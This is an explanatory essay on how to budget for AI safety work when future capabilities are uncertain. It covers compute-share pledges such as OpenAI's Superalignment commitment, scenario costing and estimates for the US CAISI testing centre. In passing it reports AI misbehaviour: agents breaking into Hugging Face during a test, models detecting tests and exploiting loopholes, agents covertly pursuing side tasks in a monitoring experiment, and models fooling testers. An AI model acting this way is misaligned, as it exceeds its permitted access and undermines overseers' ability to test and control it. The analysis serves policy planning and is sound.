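# Budgeting for AI safety work when future capabilities are unknown

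## What safety work is and why its cost depends on future capability

AI safety work is what developers, governments and outside groups do to keep AI systems from causing severe harm. It includes evaluation, safeguards, security, alignment research, monitoring and incident response. Much of it has to start months or years before the system it concerns exists, so whoever funds it must decide how much money, staff and time to commit while guessing how capable that system will be. The guess affects the budget because a more capable system generally needs more work to reach the same level of risk.

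Evaluation means finding out what a system can do and tends to do. In the procedure described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has a model make about 1,000 attempts at a set of mostly software tasks, and people then check the attempts that look like cheating. Safeguards are barriers inside a product, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with growing a pathogen. Security protects a model from theft, especially its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A typical security task is to reduce the number of employees who can copy the weights.

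Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. One task is to train a model not to cheat on its exercises and then test whether it stays honest in situations the training didn't cover. Monitoring means watching a system while it works. In an experiment in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), researchers gave AI agents a second task alongside an ordinary one, and a different model had to spot which agents were pursuing the second task. Incident response is the work that follows when something goes wrong, as it did for OpenAI in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity test.

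### What a budget counts

A planner can state a budget for all this in money, staff, compute (time on the chips that train and run models) or calendar months, but these units are hard to convert into one another. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the workweeks its researchers documented on safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September 2026, through new hires and transfers from other work. The cost of a workweek can also change quickly. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at the prices outside customers pay, 62% more than in September. If a safety researcher works the same way, that comes to $600,000 over 250 working days a year, on top of salary (OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower). A plan that fixed only the number of staff in January would have left out this expense.

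Safety work also takes months, and more money does not always shorten it. METR's 1,000 attempts should in theory take about a day, but in practice METR needs at least one to two weeks because the software breaks, some tasks need fixing, and several people have to look at the suspicious runs. A deeper inquiry takes longer. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 to find out how far AI was speeding up the company's research, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) recounts. Anyone who wants such an answer before a release has to schedule time for the work as well as budget for the salaries.

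Every measure also has an upfront cost, paid once to develop or build it, and a running cost, which lasts as long as the measure operates. For METR's tests, the upfront cost covers writing the tasks and hiring professionals to attempt them, so that METR knows how long each task takes a person. The running cost covers testing every new model on those tasks. For monitoring, the running cost can easily be the larger of the two, because the monitor has to read what the agents do for as long as they work. METR therefore varied the strength of the monitoring model relative to the agent in its experiment, because the running cost stays low if a weak, cheap model can catch a strong one.

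The distinction between one-off and recurring costs is not firm, because work paid for upfront can become outdated as models improve. METR published its first set of timed tasks in March 2025. In January 2026 it enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In its *Progress Report* for December to February, METR described the larger set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models pass so many of the tasks that the results no longer show how good they are. By May, METR had added a warning to its tracker that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and in November it released another update with far longer tasks. A funder who had budgeted for the first set as a one-off purchase would have been wrong within a year, and a test's useful life gets shorter as models improve faster.

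### Why required effort moves with capability

A budget is meant to match the required effort, which is the safety work needed to bring risk at a given capability down to a stated level. Even if that level stays fixed, the required effort changes for several separate reasons.

New abilities bring dangers that nobody had to test for before. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The tests and safeguards would have been of little use for a model too weak to help. The report also notes that testing has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. METR is considering simulations realistic enough that a model would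 not recognise them as tests. These would be a new cost that arises only because models have improved, and METR is unsure whether anyone can build them.

More capable models are more valuable to steal and attract attackers with more resources, so they need stronger security. Anthropic has tied some of its spending to a capability threshold. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the threshold is the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens inside its own AI development. In August 2026 it did not believe it had reached the threshold. After 11 weeks at the company, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with about 80% of the speed-up due to AI. According to Infobae's *Anthropic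 no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought anything from 1.3 to 3 times was plausible. Depending on where the true figure falls in that range, the security spending could be some way off or already overdue.

Safety work also grows with the length of the tasks that AI systems do on their own. A reviewer can read ten minutes' worth of an agent's work in a few minutes. Two weeks' worth takes far longer to read, and a mistake made on the second day may not show until the ninth. Tests must also get longer, because one-hour tasks don't show what a model does with a forty-hour one. People still do much of this work. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

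Because safety work takes more effort as capability rises, a budget for it contains a forecast of capability, even if no one wrote the forecast down. Researchers disagree about how steeply the effort rises. It is also unsettled how much of the effort ends up as a safety tax, the extra cost of building and using a system safely rather than without regard to safety.

### How far the forecasts lie apart

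The most widely used measure of AI capability is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on each task, then fits a curve to a model's successes and failures to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model can run unattended. METR (2026) calculated in January that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 89 days since 2024, every 131 days since 2023, and about every 196 days since 2019.

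Measurement error may explain some of that gap, but most of the difference between 89 and 196 days comes from the choice of years. When METR changed its set of tasks, the doubling time for the period since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, with no change in the models. In March METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models, and some fell by up to 20%. But ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version. (The horizons themselves were much less certain, and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.) A later fit that Poleg quotes gives about 188 days for the full series and 129 since 2023, close to the January values. A planner who uses the short figure is assuming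 that the recent pace will last, and refining the tests cannot show in advance whether it will.

METR's latest evidence narrows the range less than one might hope. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's update of 20 November, and its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's summary, some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

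Some forecasters put dates on particular milestones. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, gives some of the earliest dates. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human team in the world and no AI. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028.

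These dates had moved a long way in a short time. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had hardly changed, and the most bullish of them put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 at 50%. The largest single reason for the later change was METR's work at Anthropic. Even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' own model had given less than a 4% chance to the speed-up they inferred from METR's figures. Outsiders cannot properly check those figures, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to a notice at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). An annual budget would have relied on the August forecast until the following summer.

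Mother Jones reports that even among people who fear an AI takeover, the consensus is that the most extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months. It also reports that many premises of the community's arguments about the future are still disputed.

People also disagree about what AI can do now. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that test results greatly overstate what AI does in real research, where the work is messier, and that the gap is growing. OpenAI's own figures partly support him. In October 2026 its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. By then, METR's test tasks had been too short for the best models for months. Naam makes a good point about the current level of capability, but the success rate doubled in seven months, so progress has not stalled.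 Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 slows or levels off, continues at its current pace, or accelerates dramatically.

### What the spread does to one item of cost

Suppose a test task takes an expert 5 hours at 100 dollars an hour, so timing one person on it costs 500 dollars. Suppose also that test tasks have to lengthen as fast as the models' time horizon, which doubles every *d* days. After *t* days, timing one person costs 500 × 2^(*t*/*d*) dollars. The doubling times used here are METR's, and the other numbers are invented.

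| Doubling time | Hours per task after one year | Cost after one year | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days (full series) | 18 | 1,800 dollars | 6,600 dollars |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 35 | 3,500 dollars | 24,000 dollars |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 87 | 8,700 dollars | 151,000 dollars |

After one year, the task costs nearly five times as much on the fast trend as on the slow one. After two years, it costs about 23 times as much, and a single attempt on the fast trend would take one expert about 1,500 hours, most of a working year. The delay may then be a bigger problem than the money, because the result would arrive long after the model it was meant for.

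In practice, a tester would look for a cheaper method well before then. METR has already done so by timing people on only 5 of its 31 long tasks and using estimates for the rest. This saves most of the cost but makes the results less certain. The second assumption in the example is therefore too strict for predicting what testers will spend, but it is closer to the truth about what it would take to keep the tests as good as they were.

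### Six ways of setting the budget

Planners can set a budget for safety work despite this uncertainty in six ways. A developer can set aside a fixed share of its compute, staff or research money, whatever its systems turn out to be able to do. A planner can write several scenarios, each with its own capability trajectory (the path of what AI systems can do over time), and estimate the cost of the work each would need. A planner can also estimate the cost for each sector, meaning either a kind of safety work or a part of the economy that needs protection, and add up the estimates. Economists tend to start from the harm and base the budget on the value of the risk that the work would remove. Funders and developers can agree beforehand on triggers, which are observed capabilities or events that release money or require a safety measure. Finally, a developer or government can fix the level of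 risk it will accept and let the development dates move until the safety work is done.

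## Setting aside a fixed share of compute, staff or research money

A developer that budgets by fixed share picks a percentage, say 10% of its research compute, and gives it to safety work every year. The main advantage is that the developer doesn't have to keep forecasting. When the AI Futures Project sharply changed its forecast dates in 2026, a developer committed to 10% could have kept the same share. The amount also grows with the company, so a developer that doubles its compute gives its safety teams twice as much. Because extra compute is one of the things that make models more capable, the safety budget at least tends to rise as capabilities do.

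A reserved share also spares safety teams from competing with everyone else for resources. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) reports that researchers at OpenAI have to apply to top executives for computing "credits" before a project can start. It quotes a complaint that this gets "increasingly political" for people outside the central teams. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected that description. Safety projects are at a disadvantage in this kind of competition because their best result is that some harm doesn't happen. If the developer has already set 10% aside, a safety project only has to compete with other safety projects, and the team can hire people for work that will take years.

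Outsiders can check a percentage and compare it between companies of very different sizes, but only if the developer publishes what it counts as safety work, what total the percentage refers to, and what period it covers. OpenAI did not specify most of this when it made the best-known commitment of this kind.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than people, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Less than a year later it disbanded the team, which by then had about 25 people. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the work who said the team never received anything close to the promised amount. The team got its compute from the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter,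 and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between the quarterly meetings.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to him. But Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote publicly when he resigned that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's actual share of compute at around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

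Most sources said the team's access to compute got worse after November 2023. That month Ilya Sutskever, the team's other co-leader, voted as a board member to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who got his job back after the staff rebelled. One source said access had been bad from the beginning. The sources agreed that Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough standing in the company to argue for its compute. The public promise therefore did not work as a reserved share should, because the team still depended on a powerful advocate.

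The pledge also never had a clear method for calculating the 20%. One source told Kahn that the team didn't know whether to expect 20% each year for four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. The South China Morning Post described the pledge at the time as 20% of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which a reader could easily take to include chips the company had yet to buy.

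These readings are a long way apart. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute in the first year and doubles its supply every year, so that it has 1,500 units over four years. (The numbers are invented.)

| Reading of the pledge | Safety compute over four years | Share of all compute in those years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% a year of the first year's supply | 20 units | 1.3% |
| 20% a year of the first year's supply | 80 units | 5.3% |
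| 20% of whatever the company has each year | 300 units | 20% |

Only the last of these is a fixed share in the sense that matters here. The words "secured to date" tied OpenAI's promise to the compute it had secured by July 2023, so the amount would not have grown with the company. A pledge that people remember as a fifth of OpenAI's compute could have shrunk to little more than a hundredth. Under the version with most of the compute in the fourth year, OpenAI could have given almost nothing until 2026 without breaking its promise, and nobody could have shown a breach in time to do anything about it.

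OpenAI later said that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company and that it was keeping the commitment. Critics replied that OpenAI had announced the team and the compute in the same sentence, and that everyone close to the company had understood the compute to be for the team. The critics are right about the wording, but without a published account of the compute, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI used a comparable amount for safety elsewhere.

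### A third of research budgets

Later in 2023 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and a group of co-authors asked for more, with at least a third of AI research and development funding going to safety and ethics, according to MPost's summary, *AI Companies Should Spend 30% of Their Funding on R&D* (the headline rounds the figure down). They argued that certain problems will persist as systems become more powerful. For instance, a better model may fool its testers with false but convincing answers, and it may still fail under conditions that its training did not cover.

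The paper also argued that companies have a reason to underspend on safety, since they keep the profits from AI while society bears much of the harm. A share that applied to every company would weaken that incentive, because none could get ahead by spending less on safety than its rivals. A voluntary pledge by one company can't do this, and may leave that company worse off.

For a company with a research budget of one billion dollars, a third would be 333 million. In the same autumn, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced a fund of just over 10 million dollars for independent safety research, with money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies. The companies also had their own safety teams, so the fund was only part of their safety spending, but a third of research funding would have been a much larger commitment.

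The proposal has a broader purpose than OpenAI's pledge and a different base. "Safety and ethics" includes work on prejudice and false information, much of which is outside safety work as defined here. Research funding excludes spending on serving customers, which can use a large part of a developer's compute. The fraction is a judgement about priorities, not an estimate of how much the necessary work would cost. The co-authors didn't expect it to be enough, and they also asked for government licensing of very capable systems and for companies to state in advance what they would do if a model crossed a red line.

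### What the laboratories spend

The big laboratories do not publish a figure that anyone could compare with a quota. The best outside estimate is a staff count from a Bloomberg Opinion column that Mint carried in March 2026. The columnist asked the labs how many people they had working on safety. When they declined to answer, the columnist asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to find out. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources. It identified 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees.

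The count could be too high or too low. Glass.ai included people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, who are often outsiders paid for each flaw they report. It also counted people who try to keep chatbots from sending users into psychosis, which is safety in a wider sense than preventing severe harm. But public profiles are incomplete, and someone who works on security or monitoring may not mention it on LinkedIn.

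OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said that the numbers were too low, but none of them offered better ones. xAI did not reply. Anthropic gave the most specific objection, saying that safety was part of all its key teams, "not siloed into one function", and that the estimate of 119 people seriously understated how many of its staff spend their days reducing risks from advanced AI. That may well be true, but even if Glass.ai had missed two out of every three safety staff at the four companies, the share would still be only about 10%. The fairer complaint is that the share is calculated from all employees, including lawyers and salespeople. Safety staff would make up a larger share of research staff, though nobody outside the companies can say how much larger.

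Headcount is also becoming a worse measure of effort, because researchers now use AI agents so heavily that two teams of the same size can do very different amounts of work. Compute would be a better measure, but the public figures on it are even harder to interpret. When Chen defended OpenAI's priorities to The Irish Times in February, he said that long-term, foundational research took up most of its compute and investment, but not how much of that research was about safety.

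In August, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI expanded its monitoring to all training and testing in which its stronger models can use tools, and to all use of Astra, its most capable model, which it had not yet released. One AI system reads the model's reasoning, other programs monitor its internal state, and an automated investigator can alert staff. If staff don't clear a warning within 30 minutes, the run stops. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026) reports that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference (running a model rather than training it) that it monitors.

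This 20% can't be compared directly with the 20% from 2023, because OpenAI did not say what part of its total compute it monitors. If the monitored work takes up a tenth of the total, monitoring uses 2% of the total, and if it takes up half, 10%. By November the coverage was wider. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes monitoring the company's frontier models in most settings inside and outside the company, including all internal uses that involve tools. Monitoring presumably uses more compute as a result, unless it has become more efficient.

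Altman told the journalist Alex Heath in August that OpenAI had moved "a lot of compute", and that it had gone "not just to alignment research, but also to these new monitoring systems", according to the blog thezvi. In September, Chen told MIT Technology Review that the shift was 5 to 10% of compute. If that refers to the company's whole supply, it is a large amount of hardware. But the figure shows only the change, so readers can't work out how much compute safety work has now without knowing how much it had before. The same is true of the rise in safety workweeks that OpenAI reported.

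### Which research counts as safety

Even a developer that wanted to report its safety spending honestly would have trouble deciding what to count, because a lot of research makes a model both safer and more useful. For example, training with human feedback teaches a model to do what people want, which is a goal of alignment research and also what customers pay for.

The Superalignment team planned to create a roughly human-level AI alignment researcher and then scale it up with vast amounts of compute, according to the South China Morning Post. An AI that could do alignment research as well as a person could probably do much of the rest of AI research too, so a good part of the pledged compute might have gone into what another company would call a capability project. Connor Leahy, an AI safety advocate, made a related criticism at the time, saying that the human-level AI might run amok before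 anyone could make it solve the safety problem.

The same difficulty comes up in security and testing. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, inside several layers of isolation, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. A company worried only about thieves would pay for some of that isolation anyway. The escape exercises test both how well the barriers hold and how good the models are at hacking.

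Safety staff are hard to count if, as Anthropic says, safety is everyone's job. An engineer who makes training faster on Monday and makes the same system easier to monitor on Tuesday would count as both safety and non-safety staff. Small teams can also do important work, so headcount is a poor measure of what they have achieved. The Mint column criticizes the industry because one person was the main author of Anthropic's "constitution", the 84 pages of principles that guide its model Claude. But it also notes that a core team of about a dozen did most of DeepMind's work on protein folding, which won a Nobel Prize.

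The definition of safety work matters a great deal for a quota. Suppose a lab has 100 units of research compute and uses 5 for pure safety work, 80 for pure capability work, and 15 for projects that serve both. Then 5% of its compute goes to safety under a narrow definition that excludes the mixed projects, and 20% under a broad one that includes them. If a regulator requires 20% and accepts the broad definition, the lab complies without changing anything. If the regulator insists on the narrow one, the lab has to find 15 more units for pure safety work. It also has a reason to move safety work out of mixed projects, where that work may have been doing the most good, so that all of it counts toward the quota.

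Counting only the safety tax would be closer to what a funder wants to know, but it depends on what the lab would otherwise have done, which even the lab may not know. A more practical remedy would be to settle the categories before setting the percentage, then have an outside auditor check a sample of projects. This should be easier for compute than for staff time, because a lab can log which project used which chips. The auditor would still face many hard cases, but the lab would no longer be the only one deciding them.

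One kind of safety work may also crowd out another. Suppose a lab reserves 10 of its 100 units for safety, and monitoring takes 20% as much as the work being monitored, which is OpenAI's rate. When the lab monitors 20 units of work, monitoring uses 4 units and leaves 6 for research. When it monitors 50 units, monitoring uses all 10 and alignment research stops, even though the lab has kept its promise. This is plausible because Altman's remark suggests that OpenAI counts both kinds of work as compute for safety. Separate quotas for research and for day-to-day work such as monitoring would prevent this, but they would add a second number to argue about.

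### When the company and the risk grow at different rates

Even with clear categories, a more basic problem would remain: the amount set aside depends on the size of the company, while the effort required depends on capability. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, a company's research budget starts at $1,000 million and grows by 50% a year. The company gives 10% to safety, which is exactly enough at the start. The last two columns show the required effort if it doubles every year and if it grows by 20% a year.

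| Year | Research budget (millions) | 10% share | Required, fast growth | Required, slow growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 1,500 | 150 | 200 | 120 |
| 2 | 2,250 | 225 | 400 | 144 |
| 3 | 3,375 | 338 | 800 | 173 |

After three years, the share covers 42% of the required effort in the fast case and nearly twice the required effort in the slow one, although the company has kept its promise in both. The shortfall would be larger if a better algorithm made the models more capable without any rise in spending, or if the company lost revenue and had to cut its research while its models were still dangerous.

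Two companies can also reach the same capability with very different budgets. Suppose a second developer builds on published methods and matches the first company's original models for a tenth of the money. If it sets aside 10 percent of its budget for safety, it has 10 million dollars. Some of its safety costs will be lower because it is smaller. Monitoring costs, for example, depend on how much its models are used. But testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon costs about the same for a small developer as for a large one, and so does protecting the weights from a determined thief. If those fixed items come to 60 million dollars, the small developer's safety budget covers a sixth of them. A fixed percentage therefore suits running costs that grow with use much better than upfront costs.

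In 2026, OpenAI gave more to safety after the Hugging Face break-in and after August tests that could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability in Astra, rather than waiting for its research budget to grow. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes the company's explanation that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. OpenAI also stopped part of its training for two weeks, a delay that a quota for compute or staff doesn't measure. Anthropic has since moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

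A defender of fixed shares could answer that the percentage should be a minimum. The developer would always spend at least 10%, and more when its models require more safety work. This is sensible, and it would have helped the Superalignment team, whose problem was getting any reliable amount. But a minimum settles only the easy part of the budget, and the developer still needs another method to decide how much to add.

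The developer could also revise the percentage every year. In the example, the right share after three years is 24% if the required effort grows fast and 5% if it grows slowly, so whoever revises it has to predict which will happen. The developer adopted a fixed share to avoid forecasting, but the original choice of 10% also relied on a forecast, because it stays right only if the required effort grows at the same rate as the research budget.

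## Costing the work under several scenarios

A planner who costs by scenario has to write the forecasts down, so other people can argue with them.

The planner first chooses scenarios that state what AI systems will be able to do and when, in enough detail for someone else to work out what follows. A fast scenario, for example, might state that by the end of 2028 the best models complete month-long software projects half the time, and ten companies have such a model. The planner then lists the tasks for each scenario. Some tasks, such as testing new models for hacking ability, are on every list. Others, such as building a data centre that could protect a model's weights from a foreign intelligence service, are only on the list for the fast scenario.

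Next, the planner turns each task into staff, compute and contracts with outside specialists, and prices them. For example, a testing centre might test models for hacking ability. The numbers here are invented, except for the cost of a post. In the slow scenario, the centre tests 12 models a year and each takes one person three weeks, for a total of 36 weeks. In the fast scenario, it tests 30 models a year and each takes 20 weeks, because the models work alone for much longer and produce more for the tester to read. The total is then 600 weeks. If a person works 45 weeks a year and a post costs $350,000, the task costs $280,000 a year in the slow scenario and $4.7 million in the fast one. The cost is nearly 17 times higher because the number of models is 2.5 times higher, the time per model is nearly seven times higher, and the two increases multiply. Scenario costs therefore tend to differ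 more than the assumptions behind them.

The planner should list upfront and running costs separately and note the lead time of each task. A facility that takes two years to build won't be ready for a dangerous model that arrives in one year, however much money is available.

### Choosing a figure from the range

The planner now has several costs but usually has to ask for one sum. Choosing that sum requires a probability for each scenario. The numbers in this table are invented.

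| Scenario | Probability | Cost (millions) | Probability × cost (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 40% | $40 | $16 |
| Central | 35% | $120 | $42 |
| Fast | 25% | $900 | $225 |
| Expected cost | | | $283 |

The median cost is $120 million. Starting from the cheapest scenario, the probabilities add up to 40% at $40 million and 75% at $120 million, so the halfway point falls in the central scenario. The median is the cost of a middling outcome. It does not depend on how expensive the worst outcome is, and would still be $120 million if the fast scenario cost $9 billion.

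The expected cost, $283 million, is what the work would cost on average if the planner faced the same uncertainty many times. It suits a funder with many separate projects, who can use money left over from one to cover a shortfall in another. A government with one testing centre gets only one outcome, and $283 million would be $243 million too much in the slow scenario, $163 million too much in the central one and $617 million too little in the fast one. Even a funder with a hundred AI safety grants may not gain much from averaging, since fast progress would make most of them more expensive at once.

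A planner can also choose a coverage level, which is the probability that the available money will pay for everything, and work out how much money that requires. In the example, $120 million has only a 75% chance of being enough, so 80% coverage requires the full $900 million.

The planner can derive the 80% target by comparing the harm of underfunding with the waste of overfunding. Suppose that each dollar of necessary work left unfunded does a net four dollars of harm, and that each dollar of unnecessary funding wastes one. Let *p* be the probability that the current budget is enough. An extra dollar then wastes one dollar with probability *p* and saves four with probability 1 − *p*, so it is worth adding until *p* reaches 80%, where 4(1 − *p*) = *p*. If the harm were only two dollars, the planner could stop at 67%, and $120 million would be enough. In this example, the choice between $120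 million and $900 million depends on whether a dollar of shortfall is more or less than three times as bad as a dollar of waste.

This reasoning holds only if every extra dollar helps, which is not always true. If most of the $900 million is for one secure facility, a third of the money may pay for a building that provides no protection.

The coverage figure is also very sensitive to the probabilities. If the planner lowers the fast scenario from 25% to 19% and raises the central one to 41%, $120 million covers 81% of the probability, and the cost of 80% coverage drops from $900 million to $120 million. The expected cost falls only to $236 million and the median stays where it was. Nobody can reliably tell a 25% chance of fast progress from a 19% one. The AI Futures Project's estimate for AI that beats top experts before 2028 was a range 30 points wide. A planner who reports only the coverage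 figure is therefore giving a number that a small change of opinion could cut by 87%, and it is better to report all three, along with the probabilities. (None of them helps if every scenario shares the same mistake.)

A planner with $900 million available could spend $40 million now on the slow scenario's tasks, if the other scenarios need them too, and keep the rest in reserve. Tasks with a long lead time are an exception, because the planner may have to start them before knowing which scenario is coming true.

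### What a US testing centre would cost

The most detailed public costing of this kind is for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main office for testing advanced AI and part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and in 2026 became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

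The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimated what CAISI would need after Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out in the spring of 2026. A "limited" centre would cost $26 million a year, and an "equipped" one, able to do everything the administration has asked of CAISI, would cost $84 million. IFP put CAISI's actual budget at about $15 million, counting $10 million from Congress and a year's worth of a loan from a government technology fund.

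IFP took the tasks from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and the Commerce Secretary's announcement about the centre. To estimate the staff needed, it spoke to people at leading AI testing organisations and looked at staffing in similar bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. It estimates that a technical post costs about $350,000 a year. This is a salary of $195,200, the top step of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, multiplied by 1.8 to match the ratio of NIST's internal operating costs to its salaries. IFP applies this rate to all staff, and acknowledges that it is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers.

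The table shows how the parts add up to $84 million. IFP gives the four workstreams, the percentages and the total, and the line for leadership and support staff is the remainder.

| Item | Millions a year |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 |
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6 |
| Monitoring AI progress and running tests | $13.7 |
| Sharing findings, shaping international standards, working with industry | $10.2 |
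| Leadership and support staff (remainder) | $12.7 |
| Other overhead: 10% of all staff costs | $6.5 |
| Contracts and grants: 10% of staff and overhead | $7.1 |
| Compute: 8% of staff and overhead | $5.7 |
| Total | $84.0 |

If each post costs $350,000, the four workstreams' budgets cover about 149 posts and the remainder covers another 36, or one support post for every four technical ones. IFP says it assumed one for every six to ten, which would bring the total to between $74 million and $79 million. The shortfall from the stated total is small compared with the gap between $26 million and $84 million.

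The limited centre would run its core tests on new American and foreign models, covering critical risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It would hold meetings with outsiders twice a year and have a small team for international standards. It couldn't run hackathons or work with the Pentagon's research agency, and it could do little to help set up a planned network for banks and utilities to warn each other of AI-enabled attacks. The equipped centre would do all of this and test models more often and on more subjects.

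IFP also calculates that the US would spend $850 million a year on testing AI if it spent the same fraction of its government budget as the UK does. This is another way of budgeting by fixed share, and it doesn't show what the extra $766 million beyond IFP's $84 million for an equipped centre would buy. Comparing absolute budgets is more useful. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget, so the UK institute has roughly $80 million, close to IFP's figure. That makes $84 million a credible budget for an organisation that people know how to run, but it doesn't show that such an organisation is big enough for future models.

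### A more expensive version with a secure data centre

*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a Federation of American Scientists memo from around mid-2025, gives much larger figures. Written by a fellow on the federation's policy programme, it proposes a "CAISI+" that would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up, then $67 million to $155 million a year to run.

The running costs are closer than they look, since IFP's $84 million falls within the memo's range. The memo plans for 80 to 150 technical staff, and IFP's four workstreams pay for about 149. Over five years, though, the equipped centre would cost $420 million and CAISI+ would cost between $490 million and $1,050 million. The upfront cost accounts for most of the gap at the low end and a large part of it at the high end.

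The biggest difference from IFP's costing, which has $5.7 million a year for compute, is that the memo's money would buy a computing facility with no connection to outside networks, secure enough to withstand attacks by a foreign state. The memo argues that some tests require full access to a model's weights, so CAISI+ would have to host the model itself and would become a target for theft. The facility could be small, since the memo cites an estimate of 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with 16,000 for training one of Meta's models in 2024. Even at an assumed $50,000 a chip, 512 chips would cost only about $26 million, so most of the set-up money would presumably go on the building and its security.

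CAISI+ would also do more, warning the President and the National Security Council directly about severe AI threats and carrying out and funding research into alignment and control. If the memo's lower budget is for its lower staff number and its higher budget is for its higher one, CAISI+ would cost between $840,000 and $1 million a year per technical post, compared with about $560,000 for IFP's equipped centre.

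The two estimates rest on different expectations about AI, though neither is worked out as a set of scenarios. The secure facility makes sense if models will soon be so valuable that a foreign state would try seriously to steal them, and the memo cites researchers who expect this within several years. If models stay less dangerous than that, CAISI could do most of its testing on the developers' own systems, and the facility would be a poor use of $155 million or more.

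The memo deals with the uncertainty by spreading the work over time. In the first six months, CAISI+ would borrow access to classified computers at the Department of Energy and begin procurement for its own facility. It would start construction after 12 to 18 months and reach full capacity later. This schedule is sensible because the early steps cost little and shorten the wait if the facility turns out to be necessary. According to the memo, if a secure enough facility were not ready in time, CAISI+ could not hold model weights without an unacceptable risk of theft, which would severely limit its tests of the most advanced systems.

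### What the CAISI scenarios leave out

The two versions that IFP calls scenarios differ in how much the centre does, and AI capability is the same in both. Congress can choose between a limited and an equipped centre, but not how fast AI progresses. It would therefore make no sense to give the two versions probabilities and calculate an expected cost, and the range from $26 million to $84 million doesn't measure uncertainty about the effort required.

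A list of versions to choose from is still useful because members of Congress have to decide what they want CAISI to do, and IFP tells them what they would lose by paying less. The cost of some work also depends very little on AI capabilities. For example, sending people to meetings on international standards costs about the same whichever models exist.

But the omission weakens IFP's case for more money. IFP argues that the administration's 2027 request, which it puts at $27 million, falls short partly because officials prepared it before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared. Yet none of the costs in IFP's estimate rise when a stronger model comes out. The $27 million is close to IFP's estimate for a limited centre, and that estimate would be the same if neither model existed. IFP's calculation supports the complaint that the request is for too small a centre, but it can't show how much the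 new models added to the cost.

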